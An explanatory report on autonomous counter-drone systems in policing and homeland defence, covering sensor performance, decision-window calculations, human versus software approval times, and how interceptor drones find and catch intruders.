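# Autonomous counter-drone systems in policing and homeland defence

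## Small drones as a threat and the ways to stop them

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. A person on the ground flies it over a radio link, or onboard software steers it along a programmed route, and many models allow both. Hobbyists, film crews, surveyors and fire brigades fly small drones every day. As of October 2024, over 791,000 drones were registered with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, according to *Securing the Skies*, testimony to the US Senate for the Department of Justice and the FBI (Hardee and Torphy, 2025). That figure excludes unregistered drones.

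Counter-drone systems detect, track and identify small drones, and some can also stop them. Stopping a drone is known in law and engineering as mitigation, which covers taking control of the drone, disabling it, capturing it or destroying it. Much of this equipment comes from war zones, and police forces and homeland-defence agencies now want it for stadiums, prisons, borders and public ceremonies. In the United States, the SAFER SKIES Act of December 2025 gave trained state and local officers the authority to stop drones, which previously only federal officers had.

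Drones worry these agencies because they are cheap and fast and can fly over fences. In *Securing the Skies*, Willoughby (2025) told the same Senate hearing on behalf of the Department of Homeland Security that drones on general sale can stay up for more than 45 minutes, exceed 100 miles per hour and carry over 100 pounds, and that many cost only a few hundred dollars. No single drone does all of this, and the cheap ones carry far less. But even a small explosive charge is dangerous in a crowd, and the pilot can be far away when the drone arrives.

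### Careless, criminal and hostile intruders

Intruding drones differ first in what their operators want. A careless operator means no harm but does not know the rules or ignores them. In January 2025 a drone hit a firefighting aircraft working on the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. The collision grounded the aircraft for weeks, Willoughby reported, and the drone's pilot pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

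Criminals use drones to help commit other offences, often by smuggling goods or watching the police. Smugglers don't aim their drones at people, though the goods they deliver may be lethal. In August 2024 the Department of Justice charged 23 people with conspiring to fly drugs, mobile phones and other contraband into state prisons in Georgia. Hardee and Torphy described two networks there, each linking inmates with accomplices outside.

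A hostile operator wants to use the drone itself to hurt people or destroy something. *8 men indicted in planned drone and sniper attack* (Smyth and Tucker, 2026) describes an alleged plot against the Ultimate Fighting Championship's cage-fighting show at the White House on 14 June 2026. According to a federal affidavit, one defendant told investigators that the group planned to fly drones loaded with explosives into the event and then shoot people as they fled. Officials learned of a possible threat four days before the show and arrested five men over the weekend of the event. In July, a grand jury in Ohio indicted eight men on charges of conspiring to support terrorists and to commit murder on federal territory. Court records do not make clear how close the group came to being able to carry out the plan.

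At least one such plot has ended in a conviction. In November 2024 a jury found Edward Kelley guilty of conspiring to murder federal employees in Tennessee, partly with incendiary devices fixed to drones, and he is serving a life sentence. In both cases investigators intervened before any attack began, so neither provides much evidence of how well counter-drone systems work.

The three labels describe the operator's purpose, which nobody can tell from looking at the aircraft. In *Protecting the Homeland from Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, earlier testimony for the Department of Justice, Wiegmann (2022) described a person who used a drone to drop leaflets on spectators at two American football games in one afternoon. Wiegmann observed that, from the stands, the same flight could have been an attack with explosives or chemicals.

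### From detection to mitigation

Counter-drone systems work through some or all of a common sequence. The Department of Homeland Security's *Counter-UAS Selection Considerations* (2025), a briefing for police and other first responders, divides it into four steps. (UAS stands for "unmanned aircraft system", the government's term for a drone together with its controller and radio link.)

- **Detect.** A sensor reports that a drone, or something that might be one, is present. Depending on how the operator sets the threshold, the system may also report birds and airliners.
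- **Track and locate.** The system joins successive reports into a path, or estimates a single position, for the drone, its controller or both.
- **Classify and identify.** Classification puts the drone in a broad category, such as its type, maker or radio protocol. Identification narrows this to an exact model, or to the electronic address of one particular modem.
- **Mitigate.** The system or its operator removes the threat or reduces it.

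Agencies and manufacturers use these words differently, and "identify" is the one most likely to mislead an outsider. It means establishing what kind of drone it is, not who is flying it or why. Detection systems cannot determine intent or the level of threat, according to the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Detection* (2019), a set of technical notes for organisations considering buying such systems. The equipment has improved since 2019, but better information about the aircraft still does not reveal the operator's intent.

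Moving from the third step to the fourth requires a judgement about whether the drone is dangerous and whether stopping it is worth the risk to the people underneath. A trained officer makes this judgement in an ordinary operation, but in an autonomous interception, software decides to stop the drone and no person approves that particular target.

### What the sensors contribute and what they miss

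Radar sends out radio waves and measures their reflections, so it can detect an object that transmits nothing and measure its position, speed and direction. It is less good at telling small moving objects apart, and birds are the usual source of confusion. Buildings and trees block its view, and reflections from large objects can cause errors in the measured position.

Radio receivers detect the signals that pass between a drone and its controller. According to the Department of Defense's *Counter-UAS Operations*, they compare a signal's frequency, strength and timing with a library of known types, and with several antennas they can locate its source. That can lead officers to the controller, and so to the pilot, which makes receivers useful even to a force that cannot stop a drone. But they need a signal they can recognise, and they work less well when the library is out of date or when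 many phones and other wireless devices are in use nearby, as in a full stadium.

Ordinary and infrared cameras let a person confirm that a detected object is a drone and not a bird. They are poor at searching the sky, so a radar or radio receiver usually has to point them, and their automatic tracking can switch to a passing bird or aircraft. Microphones detect drones by the sound of their motors and propellers. They help where radar and radio reception are limited, but other noise in the area can interfere with detection. The FAA classed cameras and microphones as secondary sensors, useful mainly for checking what radar or radio receivers have already found.

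Buyers combine sensors for this reason, and the combination can cut false alarms. Independent figures on how well each part performs are scarce, which makes the Department of Homeland Security's field tests from 2021 to 2025 useful. The department published sample results without naming the products:

| Equipment tested | How often it found the drone |
|---|---|
| Short-range radar | Located it at least once in 65% of flights |
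| Rotating radar, with a camera | Radar 67 of 112 opportunities; camera 57 of 112 |
| Radio receiver, with a small radar | Receiver located it at least once in 73% of flights; radar in 53% |

Recognition varied even more than detection. The rotating radar classified 66 of the 67 drones it detected. The short-range radar, which uses a machine-learning model to interpret an object's speed and echo, classified only 20 of 132. These results cover a few products under test conditions, and a well-planned installation might do better. Still, an officer with only one of these sensors should expect to miss some drones altogether, and an autonomous system would work from the same data.

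### Ways of stopping a drone, and what each leaves behind

The most common response is to find the pilot and ask for the drone to land, which requires no mitigation equipment. The Department of Homeland Security noted that state and local officers usually do this, and FBI teams also look for pilots. Wiegmann and Wheeler (2024), in *Safeguarding the Homeland from Unmanned Aerial Systems*, told Congress that in 139 operations at large events the bureau had detected 1,624 drones flying illegally, located the operator 500 times and attempted technical mitigation against 129 drones, about 8 per cent of those detected. When the pilot cooperates, the drone can land without falling on anyone. But the search takes time, and a pilot who means harm may speed up the attack if they see police approaching.

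In a radio takeover, the counter-drone system imitates the pilot's controller and sends commands over the drone's control link to make it land or leave. At its best, this is the cleanest method because it leaves the drone undamaged at a spot the officers chose. Whether it works depends heavily on the drone's model and radio protocol. Cruder interference with the link may make the drone hover, land at once or crash. When several drones are in the air, the operator must also be sure to take over the right one.

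Jamming drowns out a drone's control or navigation signals with radio noise. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that losing the link can cause a drone to land or return to its operator. Officers do not choose which of these happens. Jamming also affects other users of the same frequencies. Broadband jamming fills whole bands, which may carry public wireless networks, phone calls, emergency communications and the signals of other counter-drone equipment. Targeted jamming follows the drone's own pattern of frequencies, which reduces interference with other users but does not always prevent it.

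Nets catch the drone physically. An officer can fire one from a handheld gun, a fixed launcher can fire one automatically, or an interceptor drone can carry one into the air. An interceptor drone is sent up to catch, ram or disable another drone in flight. Net guns reach about 300 metres at most. If nothing holds the net after the catch, it falls to the ground with the drone. For the 2026 World Cup, the authorities chose an interceptor from the company Fortem that fires a net on a tether and tows the captured drone away. It was the only physical interceptor publicly known to be among the systems selected, according to *Playbook or Rental?* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

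An interceptor drone can also stop an intruder by crashing into it on purpose. Pieces of both drones may then fall uncontrolled, along with their batteries and whatever the intruder was carrying.

High-energy lasers burn or overheat part of a drone until it can no longer fly. They launch no projectile or second aircraft, but the drone still falls, and a beam that misses continues to whatever is behind the target. US forces used lasers against drones along the Mexican border early in 2026. ABC News' *At World Cup stadiums, there will be zero tolerance for drones* (2026) reported that the FBI had no plans to use lasers or otherwise shoot down drones during the World Cup, because wreckage falling over a city would be dangerous. The FBI preferred to disable a drone electronically and land it safely.

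A counter-drone method that works well over a desert or a military range may be close to useless over a full stadium. This leaves police with taking control of the drone, some jamming, and tethered nets, none of which suits every drone or condition.

### Why agencies want more capacity

CSIS reports that stadiums and other venues have asked the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security for counter-drone help 121,000 times since 2018 and received it 77 times. The official record supports the claim that there is a shortage of such help, but does not support the ratio CSIS gives.

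The larger number matches Wiegmann's testimony of July 2022, but Wiegmann gave the number of FBI operations as 70, not 77. Wiegmann counted events for which local, state and federal officials had requested a risk assessment and rating, a step that could lead to counter-drone support. Such a request is different from a venue asking for a counter-drone team, and the count stopped in 2022. By December 2024 the figures had risen to 139 operations and over 240,000 events, which Wiegmann and Wheeler described only as events where protection could have been authorised. Seven months later, Hardee and Torphy gave the same total of events but just 73 operations. A running total should not fall, so they may have been counting a narrower class of operation.

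All of these counts exclude the Department of Homeland Security. Willoughby reports that it had deployed counter-drone equipment nearly 1,500 times since 2019, but those deployments protected federal facilities and other assets as well as events. Wiegmann and Wheeler state that the two departments receive thousands of requests a year from state and local agencies and lack the resources to fill them, which is a plainer measure of unmet demand.

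The other much-quoted statistic comes from American football. Lanier (2024), the National Football League's chief of security, told Congress that the league had tracked about a dozen drone incursions at games in the 2017 season, 67 in 2018, 2,537 in 2022 and 2,845 in 2023. CSIS repeats the first and last figures correctly. The counts are the league's own, and Lanier presented them as part of a case for giving local police more power. She acknowledged that tracking had improved over the period, but argued that the totals were still undercounts. Some of the rise since 2017 must come from better equipment. The count rose by 12 per cent between 2022 and 2023, compared with the 20,000 per cent that Lanier gave for the whole period.

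Federal prisons show a similar pattern. Staff reported 23 incursions and sightings in 2018 and 479 in 2024, but the Bureau of Prisons adopted a formal reporting policy only in 2018, and from 2021 it installed detection systems at 64 of its 121 facilities. These records therefore can't show how much of the increase came from more flights and how much from better detection and reporting. Either way, the workload has grown, because someone must assess each detected drone. Federal agencies seized more than 700 drones during the World Cup alone, according to the Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026).

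Automation is attractive partly because operators have so little time to decide. CSIS reports that officials running the tournament's air defence estimated they had roughly 90 seconds after detection to make a decision. Trained people are also scarce. The FBI's national training centre had trained only 61 officers from 46 agencies by 1 July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026).

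## How much time there is to decide

The decision window is the time a counter-drone crew has to judge an approaching drone and order a response. It is shorter than the drone's approach because sensors need time to establish that the object is a drone, and the response needs time to reach it. The window may last more than a minute or be zero, depending mainly on how far away the sensors detect the drone and how fast it flies.

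### Calculating the decision window

For a drone flying straight towards a protected site, the calculation is:

> decision window = (detection range − stopping distance) ÷ speed − (confirmation time + launch time + interceptor's flight time)

The detection range is the drone's distance from the site when a sensor first detects it. The stopping distance is the closest the crew can let it come. The drone's travel time between the two is the difference in distance divided by its speed. Subtracting the time needed to confirm the target, launch an interceptor drone and fly it to the intruder gives the time left to decide.

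Suppose the crew must stop the drone 300 metres away and the delays add up to 32 seconds: 12 for confirmation, 10 for launch and 10 for the interceptor's flight. These figures are illustrative and describe no particular product.

| Detection range | Drone's speed | Travel time to 300 m | Decision window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 15 m/s (34 mph) | 113 s | about 81 s |
| 2 km | 40 m/s (89 mph) | 42.5 s | about 10 s |
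| 800 m | 40 m/s (89 mph) | 12.5 s | none (19.5 s too late) |

With 81 seconds, an officer can study the camera picture and radio a colleague on the ground, but 10 seconds allows only one look and one decision. If the sensors don't detect the fast drone until it is 800 metres away, it reaches the site in 20 seconds. The interceptor needs 32 seconds even if no time is spent deciding, so instant approval by a person or software would not help.

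An extra 100 metres of detection range adds almost seven seconds to the decision window against a drone flying at 15 m/s, but only two and a half against one flying at 40 m/s. There is no time to decide unless sensors detect the faster drone more than 1,580 metres away, or the slower one more than 780 metres away. Cutting a second from the launch time adds a second to the window whatever the drone's speed.

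A different method of mitigation can therefore change the result. The manufacturer Sentrycs, whose radio-takeover equipment CSIS lists among the systems used at the World Cup, says it usually takes under three seconds to take control of a drone. If takeover takes three seconds instead of the 20 allowed for launch and flight, there are about 27 seconds to decide when the fast drone is detected at 2 km. The fast drone detected at 800 metres still gets through, but by less than three seconds.

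Fences and locked doors give guards more time to respond to an intruder on foot by slowing the intruder down after the alarm. In *CUAS Security Education*, a paper from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, Stubbs, Kouhestani and colleagues (2018) found no effective way to delay a drone from entering a site's airspace, and concluded that the extra time has to come from detecting it earlier. They also noted that methods that leave the drone intact are generally slower than destroying it, which makes the choice difficult for police when a drone is above a crowd.

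*A Methodology for Countering Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a NATO-affiliated body, warns that defenders will generally detect small, low-flying drones later than large military drones or fighter aircraft, and will have much less time to react. The formula also applies only if the drone is detected. In the Department of Homeland Security's field tests, one short-range radar never located the drone in about a third of flights, so the time available to decide could not be calculated for those flights.

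### The 90-second estimate

CSIS reported the World Cup officials' estimate of roughly 90 seconds from detection but did not name the officials or cite a document, and they do not appear to have published the estimate themselves. The estimate also doesn't include a drone speed or detection range, so outsiders cannot check it.

The 90 seconds are counted "from detection", so they seem to include time to confirm the target and perhaps to respond. If they also had to cover all 32 seconds of delay in the worked cases, 58 seconds would remain for judgement. To leave 90 seconds before a drone comes within 300 metres, detection must occur at about 1.65 km if the drone flies at 15 m/s, or 3.9 km if it flies at 40 m/s.

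Those distances are well inside the no-fly zones. The FAA banned drone flights within three nautical miles (about 5.6 km) of certain World Cup stadiums, according to the Miami Herald's *Inside the FBI's battle to keep drones out of World Cup sites* (2026). A drone crossing that boundary at 40 m/s would take about 131 seconds to come within 300 metres of the stadium. The officials may therefore have expected to detect some drones well after they entered the zone, or to face drones that took off inside it or flew faster than 40 m/s.

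James Peaco, the FBI agent overseeing counter-drone operations in Los Angeles, told the newspaper that agents have "a short period of time to determine if it is a threat", without giving a number. The Coast Guard, which protected the matches at Levi's Stadium in California, gives more detail in *One day protecting the World Cup* (Murray, 2026). At the end of the match between Algeria and Jordan, a drone headed quickly towards the stadium. A police officer drove towards it under emergency lights while operators tracked it and a colleague stood by with an interceptor drone. Within four minutes, and without launching the interceptor, officers had found the drone and its pilot, who had wanted a video of the match.

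Murray's four minutes and the 90 seconds measure different things. Her figure runs until officers found the pilot, and she gives neither the drone's speed nor its distance at detection. If the drone had been 90 seconds away, the crew would have had to decide well before the search ended whether to launch the interceptor or rely on the search. Her article appeared on the Coast Guard's own news site, and the Coast Guard has little reason to dwell on close calls.

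Brock Whorton, a watch commander who has done counter-drone work since 2021, recalled feeling at first that every drone demanded frantic speed. With experience, Whorton said, "I realized you have time to make decisions." That is believable for the usual drones around a stadium, which mostly belong to hobbyists, but it is little evidence of how much time there is when a fast drone is on a direct course.

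Finding the pilot can also be quicker than it was at Levi's Stadium. At the Super Bowl, agents using their own drones as lookouts could see suspected pilots within about 60 seconds, according to the trade publication Autonomy Global's *FIFA’s World Cup Will Be America’s Biggest Counter‑UAS Stress Test*. Under the World Cup estimate, that would leave 30 seconds to respond to the drone.

### How long the sensors take

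Sensors with different ranges can confirm each other's detections only once the drone is within range of all of them. Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, timed this process in a computer simulation. An intruding drone flew in from the sea at 6 m/s over a 400-metre-square stretch of coast, towards a radar, radio receiver, microphone and camera. The software registered a candidate threat only when the radar and radio receiver agreed, and a confirmed threat only when the camera also agreed. It needed a supervisor's authorisation to send a drone to intercept. A script played the supervisor and approved immediately, so the timings exclude human deliberation.

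Over 20 runs, the average time from the first sensor report to an authorised interception was 12.2 seconds, with a standard deviation of a quarter of a second. Nearly all of that time was spent waiting for the intruder to enter each sensor's area of coverage. The microphone detected it first, followed by the radio receiver at 6.8 seconds, the radar at 10.9 and the camera at 12.0. The software took less than a millisecond to combine the radar and radio reports.

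The measured time depends a good deal on when the clock starts. With the microphone switched off, the same process took 5.4 seconds, because timing began later, at the first radio detection. The microphone lengthened the measured time without slowing the process, because it gave an earlier warning that the software could not act on until the other sensors confirmed it.

This result is close to the 12 seconds allowed for confirmation in the worked cases, but it does not establish a general rule. The simulated intruder, flying at 6 m/s, covered about 73 metres in that time. A drone at 40 m/s would cover the same distance in under two seconds. Sensors placed further apart would take longer to agree. When the intruder came from either of two other directions, it never entered the fixed camera's view, and the software confirmed no threat in any of the 20 runs for each direction.

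*CUAS Security Performance Metrics and Requirements* (Russell, 2019), a set of slides from Sandia, gives separate ranges for sensing, assessing and neutralising a drone. In its made-up example, the system senses a drone at 1,000 metres, can assess what it is at 500 and neutralises it at 300, taking 60 seconds to do so. A drone flying at 15 m/s takes 33 seconds to reach the 500-metre mark, and until then an operator has an alert but no way to check it. The drone would reach the site 33 seconds later, before a 60-second response started after the assessment could finish. A buyer who looks only at the 1,000-metre figure would badly overestimate the time available.

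Borghoff and colleagues also tested how long a supervisor could wait. Approval five or ten seconds after the threat was first confirmed led to an interception order in every run, while approval after 20 seconds never did. The camera could see the intruder for about eight and a half seconds, and the software treated each confirmation as valid for ten seconds, so the evidence expired after about 18.5 seconds. The designers chose the ten-second limit so that the system would not act on stale information. An officer would therefore face two deadlines, set by the drone's approach and the age of the evidence. Even with an 81-second decision window, the officer could lose the chance to approve unless the camera kept the drone in view.

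The simulation covers a single scenario with artificial sensor data, and times at a real site could be quite different. Even 20 successes out of 20 are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 16 per cent.

Radio receivers add another kind of delay when they have to search many frequencies in turn. Upadhyay, Paudyal and colleagues (2026), in *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection*, timed two laboratory receivers listening for the link between a consumer drone and its controller. A full scan covered 20 slices of the radio spectrum, and a shortened scan covered the eight that had been most informative in earlier recordings. They ran each version 20 times, ten with each of two drone models.

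| Scan | Planned listening time | Average total time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 24 s | 82.9 s | 71–97 s |
| Shortened | 8 s | 28.9 s | 23–37 s |

In both versions, roughly 70 per cent of the time went on starting the receivers, retuning them, moving data to the computer, writing files and repeating failed recordings, rather than on listening. Upadhyay and colleagues did not time these steps separately. If the receivers were already running when a drone appeared, some of these steps would be unnecessary.

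If these times replace the 12 seconds for confirmation in the formula, the shortened scan would leave about 64 seconds to decide on a drone detected at 2 km and flying at 15 m/s, and the full scan would leave about 10. At 40 m/s, neither scan would leave any time. But the receivers were indoors, between 1.5 and 2.5 metres from the equipment they were monitoring, so the experiment cannot show how long a commercial system needs outdoors.

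The shortened scan produced the same results as the full one when the software was tuned to each drone model, but not when one setting was used for several models. In a larger set of recordings covering three models, a stricter setting reduced false alarms from controllers with no drone switched on, but left 42 per cent of shortened scans undecided. Running another scan after an undecided one takes the operator about half a minute more.

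Some sensors are much quicker. *Early UAV Detection Using 5G NR LEO Downlinks for Passive ISAC* (2026) describes an experimental detector that uses 5G signals from low-orbit satellites. The paper reports that the detector took an average of one second to raise an alert and that its final detections were correct in 92.9 per cent of 2,048 attempts. An alert that fast would save most of the scanning time, but the crew would still have to find out what kind of drone it was and what it was doing.

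### How long people take

Once the sensors have reported, someone has to decide whether the alarm is real and how to respond. According to Murray, the mission commander at Levi's Stadium followed a set sequence: confirm the drone's track, check it against the FAA's list of approved flights, evaluate the threat, coordinate with officers on the ground and choose a response. Murray does not say how long each step took. Russell names human response time, along with terrain and weather, as a constraint on any counter-drone system, but does not give a figure for it.

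Some steps need more judgement than others. Before another match at the stadium, an operator cleared a drone by checking its serial number against the approved list, which software could do almost instantly. Evaluating the threat is harder to hand over to software, and a person's speed at it doesn't measure how good their judgement is under pressure.

Some of the human delay comes from how agencies are organised. At the World Cup, the FBI was in command in Los Angeles, Miami and New York, while parts of the Department of Homeland Security covered the other eight US host cities. At a planning exercise in January 2026, according to CSIS, Rear Admiral Gregory Newkirk of US Northern Command said the aim was to avoid a crisis in which agencies were "looking around the room" for the person in charge. In Santa Clara, the FBI, the FAA, the Coast Guard and local police shared an operations room, but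 the interceptor's operator was at the stadium a few miles away and texted for updates. JAPCC suggests reviewing air-defence procedures and probably delegating authority to decide, which could save time without giving the decision to a machine.

Software takes time too. Simple rules like those in the coastal simulation run in a fraction of a second, but generative AI models can take much longer. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) tested generative models on a small computer of the kind a drone could carry. The fastest of these took about four seconds per decision and another took about 17, in which time a drone at 40 m/s flies 680 metres. The task was occasional mission planning, not counter-drone work, and a system on the ground could use a more powerful computer.

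Replacing a person's approval with software therefore matters only when there is some time for a decision, but less than a person needs. Suppose an officer needs eight seconds to judge one drone. With the stopping distance and delays used above, instant software approval would change the outcome for a drone at 40 m/s only if the sensors first detected it between 1,580 and 1,900 metres away. If they detected it any closer, the interceptor would arrive too late even with instant approval, while beyond 1,900 metres the officer would have time to decide. For a drone at 15 m/s, the band is 780 to 900 metres. Faster approval is worth having within these narrow bands, but an argument for automation based on a single drone applies only there.

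### Several drones at once

An officer has less time to decide on each drone when several arrive together. If the officer needs eight seconds per drone and handles ten one by one, the last decision comes after 80 seconds. For ten drones detected together at 2 km and flying at 15 m/s, that just fits into the 81-second window. At 40 m/s, the window closes while the officer is still considering the second drone.

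Extra staff shorten the queue. Two officers dividing ten drones between them need 40 seconds and five need 16, but judging all ten within the ten-second window would take ten officers, and few agencies have that many. In *Countering The Threats From Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2023), the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) advises sites with few control-room operators that they will need a highly automated system. Its guidance covers equipment for detecting, tracking and identifying drones, so it supports automating the screens and alerts but does not address whether software should order an interception.

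If ten drones appear at once and each needs separate consideration, the officer takes 80 seconds to decide on them all. If they appear five seconds apart, the officer decides on the tenth drone 35 seconds after it is detected, and if they appear eight seconds apart, no queue forms. An officer might also treat a tight formation as one target and approve a response to the whole group. That could cut the time to nearly that of a single decision, but it risks stopping a harmless drone that happened to be flying nearby.

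The equipment can also cause delays when several drones arrive together. In Russell's example, the system needs 60 seconds to neutralise a drone and can deal with only one at a time, so ten drones would take ten minutes. Cutting human judgement from 80 seconds to zero would make little difference there, and the money would be better spent on more interceptors. With radio takeover at three seconds per drone, the equipment could deal with ten in half a minute, and an officer who needed eight seconds for each would slow it down. Sentrycs advises buyers to ask what happens while a system is busy with one drone.

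When a crew cannot deal with every drone in time, it matters which ones it takes first. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (Pandey and Muniraj, 2026) proposes software that assigns defending drones according to how soon each attacker would enter the protected zone and how uncertain the sensor data are. It can reassign the defenders as the attack develops, within limits that stop them switching targets too often. Pandey and Muniraj prove that the first capture will follow detection within a finite time, but that time can still be too long, and the proof does not cover the remaining attackers.

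Software can also rank incoming drones by urgency and leave the decisions to a person. Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, trained a program in simulation to produce such a ranking, which can go either to an automatic controller or to a human operator. When an officer makes the decisions, each drone still takes eight seconds, but if there is time for only one decision, the officer is more likely to spend it on the most urgent drone.

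## How an interceptor drone catches another drone

Once a crew has chosen which drone to stop, an interceptor drone has to reach it, find it in the air, and net or ram it. Software can fly the interceptor nearly all the way. In the US system with the fullest public description, the operator makes their main decision when the interceptor is already close to its target.

### From the first position to the launch

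An interception starts when a ground sensor, usually a radar, picks up the target's approximate position. Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) write in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* that ground radar can typically guide an interceptor to within a few hundred metres of its target. That is accurate enough to send the interceptor to the right area, but not to aim a net. Software produces the track automatically, and an operator can dismiss it as a bird or an approved flight before the interceptor takes off.

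If a site has several launchers, a person or a program then chooses which interceptor to send. The nearest or fastest may not arrive first, because it may face the wrong way, take longer to launch or have to fly round an obstacle. *Minimum-Time Interceptor Selection and Obstacle-Avoiding Path Planning for Heterogeneous UAVs* (Rizvi and Akter, 2026) describes a program that makes this choice quickly. It works out the earliest time each interceptor could arrive, ignoring turns and obstacles, and discards any that could not beat the best full route found so far. In simulations with eight interceptors, this cut computing time by about 85 per cent and chose the same interceptor as a full search. The program assumes that the target flies straight at a constant speed, so it would have to start again if the intruder turned. An operator could overrule the choice, but would seldom have a reason to.

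After launch, the interceptor heads for a predicted meeting point. Suppose an intruder 1,200 metres away flies straight at a stadium at 15 m/s, and an interceptor leaves the stadium at 30 m/s. The gap closes at 45 m/s, so they meet after about 27 seconds, 800 metres out. If the launch takes ten seconds, they meet 700 metres out. The autopilot can update the meeting point as new radar positions arrive, and the operator can redirect the interceptor or call it back.

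Officers can gain time by launching the interceptor before they decide whether to stop the drone. In the earlier example of a drone detected at 2 km and flying at 40 m/s, the officer had about 10 seconds to decide because the interceptor stayed on the ground until then. If the interceptor took off as soon as the sensors confirmed the drone, and needed approval only for the final attack, the officer would have nearly 30 seconds. The drawback is that every alarm that looked serious would put an extra aircraft in the air, perhaps near a crowd, and most of those alarms would turn out to be caused by hobbyists.

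### Finding the target

Near the meeting point, the interceptor has to find the intruder with its own sensor. Most experimental interceptors use a camera. Software looks for drones in each frame, draws a box round anything that resembles one, and estimates its distance from the width of the box:

> distance = focal length in pixels × real width of the drone ÷ width of the drone in the image

The camera used by van Hamersveld and colleagues has a focal length of about 1,108 pixels. If a drone 1.7 metres wide takes up 20 pixels in the image, it is about 94 metres away. The software has to assume the drone's real width, so a drone half as wide as assumed is only half as far away as calculated.

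A program called a Kalman filter smooths these estimates into a track and extends it briefly when the camera loses the target. If the interceptor sends its pictures to the ground, the operator can now use the close-up view to check that it is following the right object.

### Steering onto a collision course

Sailors know that two ships will collide if each stays on the same bearing from the other while the distance between them shrinks. Proportional navigation, a standard steering rule for guided missiles, puts an interceptor on such a course deliberately. Whenever the line of sight to the target starts to turn, the interceptor accelerates sideways to stop it turning:

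> sideways acceleration = constant × closing speed × rate at which the line of sight turns

Engineers usually choose a constant between 3 and 5. With a constant of 3, a closing speed of 30 m/s and a line of sight turning at 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) per second, the rule gives an acceleration of 3 × 30 × 0.1 = 9 m/s², slightly less than that of gravity. An interceptor flying at 30 m/s would then turn with a radius of 100 metres. Once the line of sight stops turning, the required acceleration falls to zero and the interceptor flies straight to the collision.

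Errors take more acceleration to correct as the gap closes. If the target drifts sideways at 3 m/s relative to the interceptor, the line of sight turns at 0.1 radians per second when they are 30 metres apart and at 0.3 when they are 10 metres apart. At 10 metres, the rule requires an acceleration of 27 m/s², which may be more than a small aircraft can manage.

Pilots can fly this last stretch by hand, and van Hamersveld and colleagues report that most interceptors used against military drones are still flown that way. When software does the steering, it may send new commands 50 times a second. A supervisor can't correct each command and can only let the pursuit continue or stop it.

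### The last moment to call it off

While the radio link works, an operator can in principle cancel an interception until the net fires or the interceptor can no longer turn away. Both points come very late in the interception, and the operator has to act some time before them to cancel it.

*Vision-Based Cooperative MAV-Capturing-MAV* (Zheng, Mi and colleagues, 2025) describes interceptors built to fire their nets automatically. The software predicts the space the net will sweep through and fires once the target has stayed inside it for half a second, a delay meant to prevent accidental captures. In a simulation, the net reached the target about a quarter of a second after firing. An operator can't study a picture and cancel the shot in half a second, so in practice they must object before the target enters that space.

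The last moment to call off an interceptor that rams its target depends on the interceptor's speed and agility. If it must move three metres sideways to miss and can accelerate sideways at 9 m/s², the manoeuvre takes about 0.8 seconds. If the operator's reaction and the command's transmission take another second, the order to break off must come at least 1.8 seconds before impact. The two drones are then about 55 metres apart at a closing speed of 30 m/s, and about 110 metres apart at 60 m/s. On these illustrative figures, an operator who waits for a close-up picture may get it too late to call off the attack.

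An interceptor can also break off by itself when it loses its target, but designers disagree about how soon it should do so. In *Project SCOUT*, Yousuf, Cai and colleagues (2026) programmed their drone to stop moving when its latest detection was out of date, and to discard the target after half a second without a new one. Van Hamersveld and colleagues' interceptor kept following its filter's estimate for several seconds. Continuing the pursuit helps an interceptor find a real target again after a brief loss, but it also prolongs the pursuit of a wrong one. Van Hamersveld and colleagues' interceptor also continued its attack after a miss. When it passed an imaginary target in test flights, it turned sharply to bring the target back into view, because every successful training run had ended at the moment of interception.

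### Simulations and small demonstrations

Van Hamersveld and colleagues simulated more than 48,000 interceptions to compare three ways of steering. The first was proportional navigation, using the interceptor's own speed in place of closing speed, which a single camera can only estimate roughly. The second was pure pursuit, which points the interceptor at the target's current position. The third was a neural network trained by trial and error in a simulator to turn filtered camera data directly into throttle and rudder movements.

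The network did best under most conditions. Against quickly accelerating targets it succeeded in 78 per cent of runs, compared with 62 per cent for pure pursuit and 54 per cent for proportional navigation. Much of the difference came from the camera. Proportional navigation aims ahead of the target, which can then slip out of a fixed camera's view, while pure pursuit keeps it near the centre. In the hardest stages, both simpler rules did about as well with an ideal camera as the network did with a realistic one, so better cameras might help as much as better steering.

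The network's success rate was 83 per cent when it chased a target from behind but 58 per cent when it met one head-on. It had trained mainly on chases, which may explain part of the gap. Police will usually face the head-on case, since they will launch the interceptor from the place they are protecting, such as a stadium, towards the incoming drone.

A different approach uses two interceptors and needs only their distances from the target. *Autonomous 3D Moving Target Encirclement and Interception with Range Measurement* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of guard drones that circle a vehicle on opposite sides. When a hostile drone comes within a set distance of the vehicle, the guards circle the intruder instead. If the intruder comes closer still, they tighten the circle until they hit it. Software makes each change based on the estimated distance, so the design has no step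 for a person to approve the collision.

In simulation, the guards could estimate the intruder's position to within about five centimetres once they were circling it. The real demonstration, which gives no success rate, lasted about 50 seconds and ended in a controlled collision between small, cheap drones. The guards were too small to carry the intended microphones and computers, so computers on the ground flew them and inferred the distances from a map made beforehand. The hostile drone appears to have run the same mapping software, which a real intruder would not do. The demonstration showed that the manoeuvre is possible with good position data, but not how the guards would get that data.

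Project SCOUT tested a drone that blocks an intruder instead of catching it. Yousuf and colleagues flew it in a 40-metre hall, where it moved only sideways and up and down, like a goalkeeper, while a person flew a small drone towards it. The blocking drone did all its computing on board, processing about 48 images per second.

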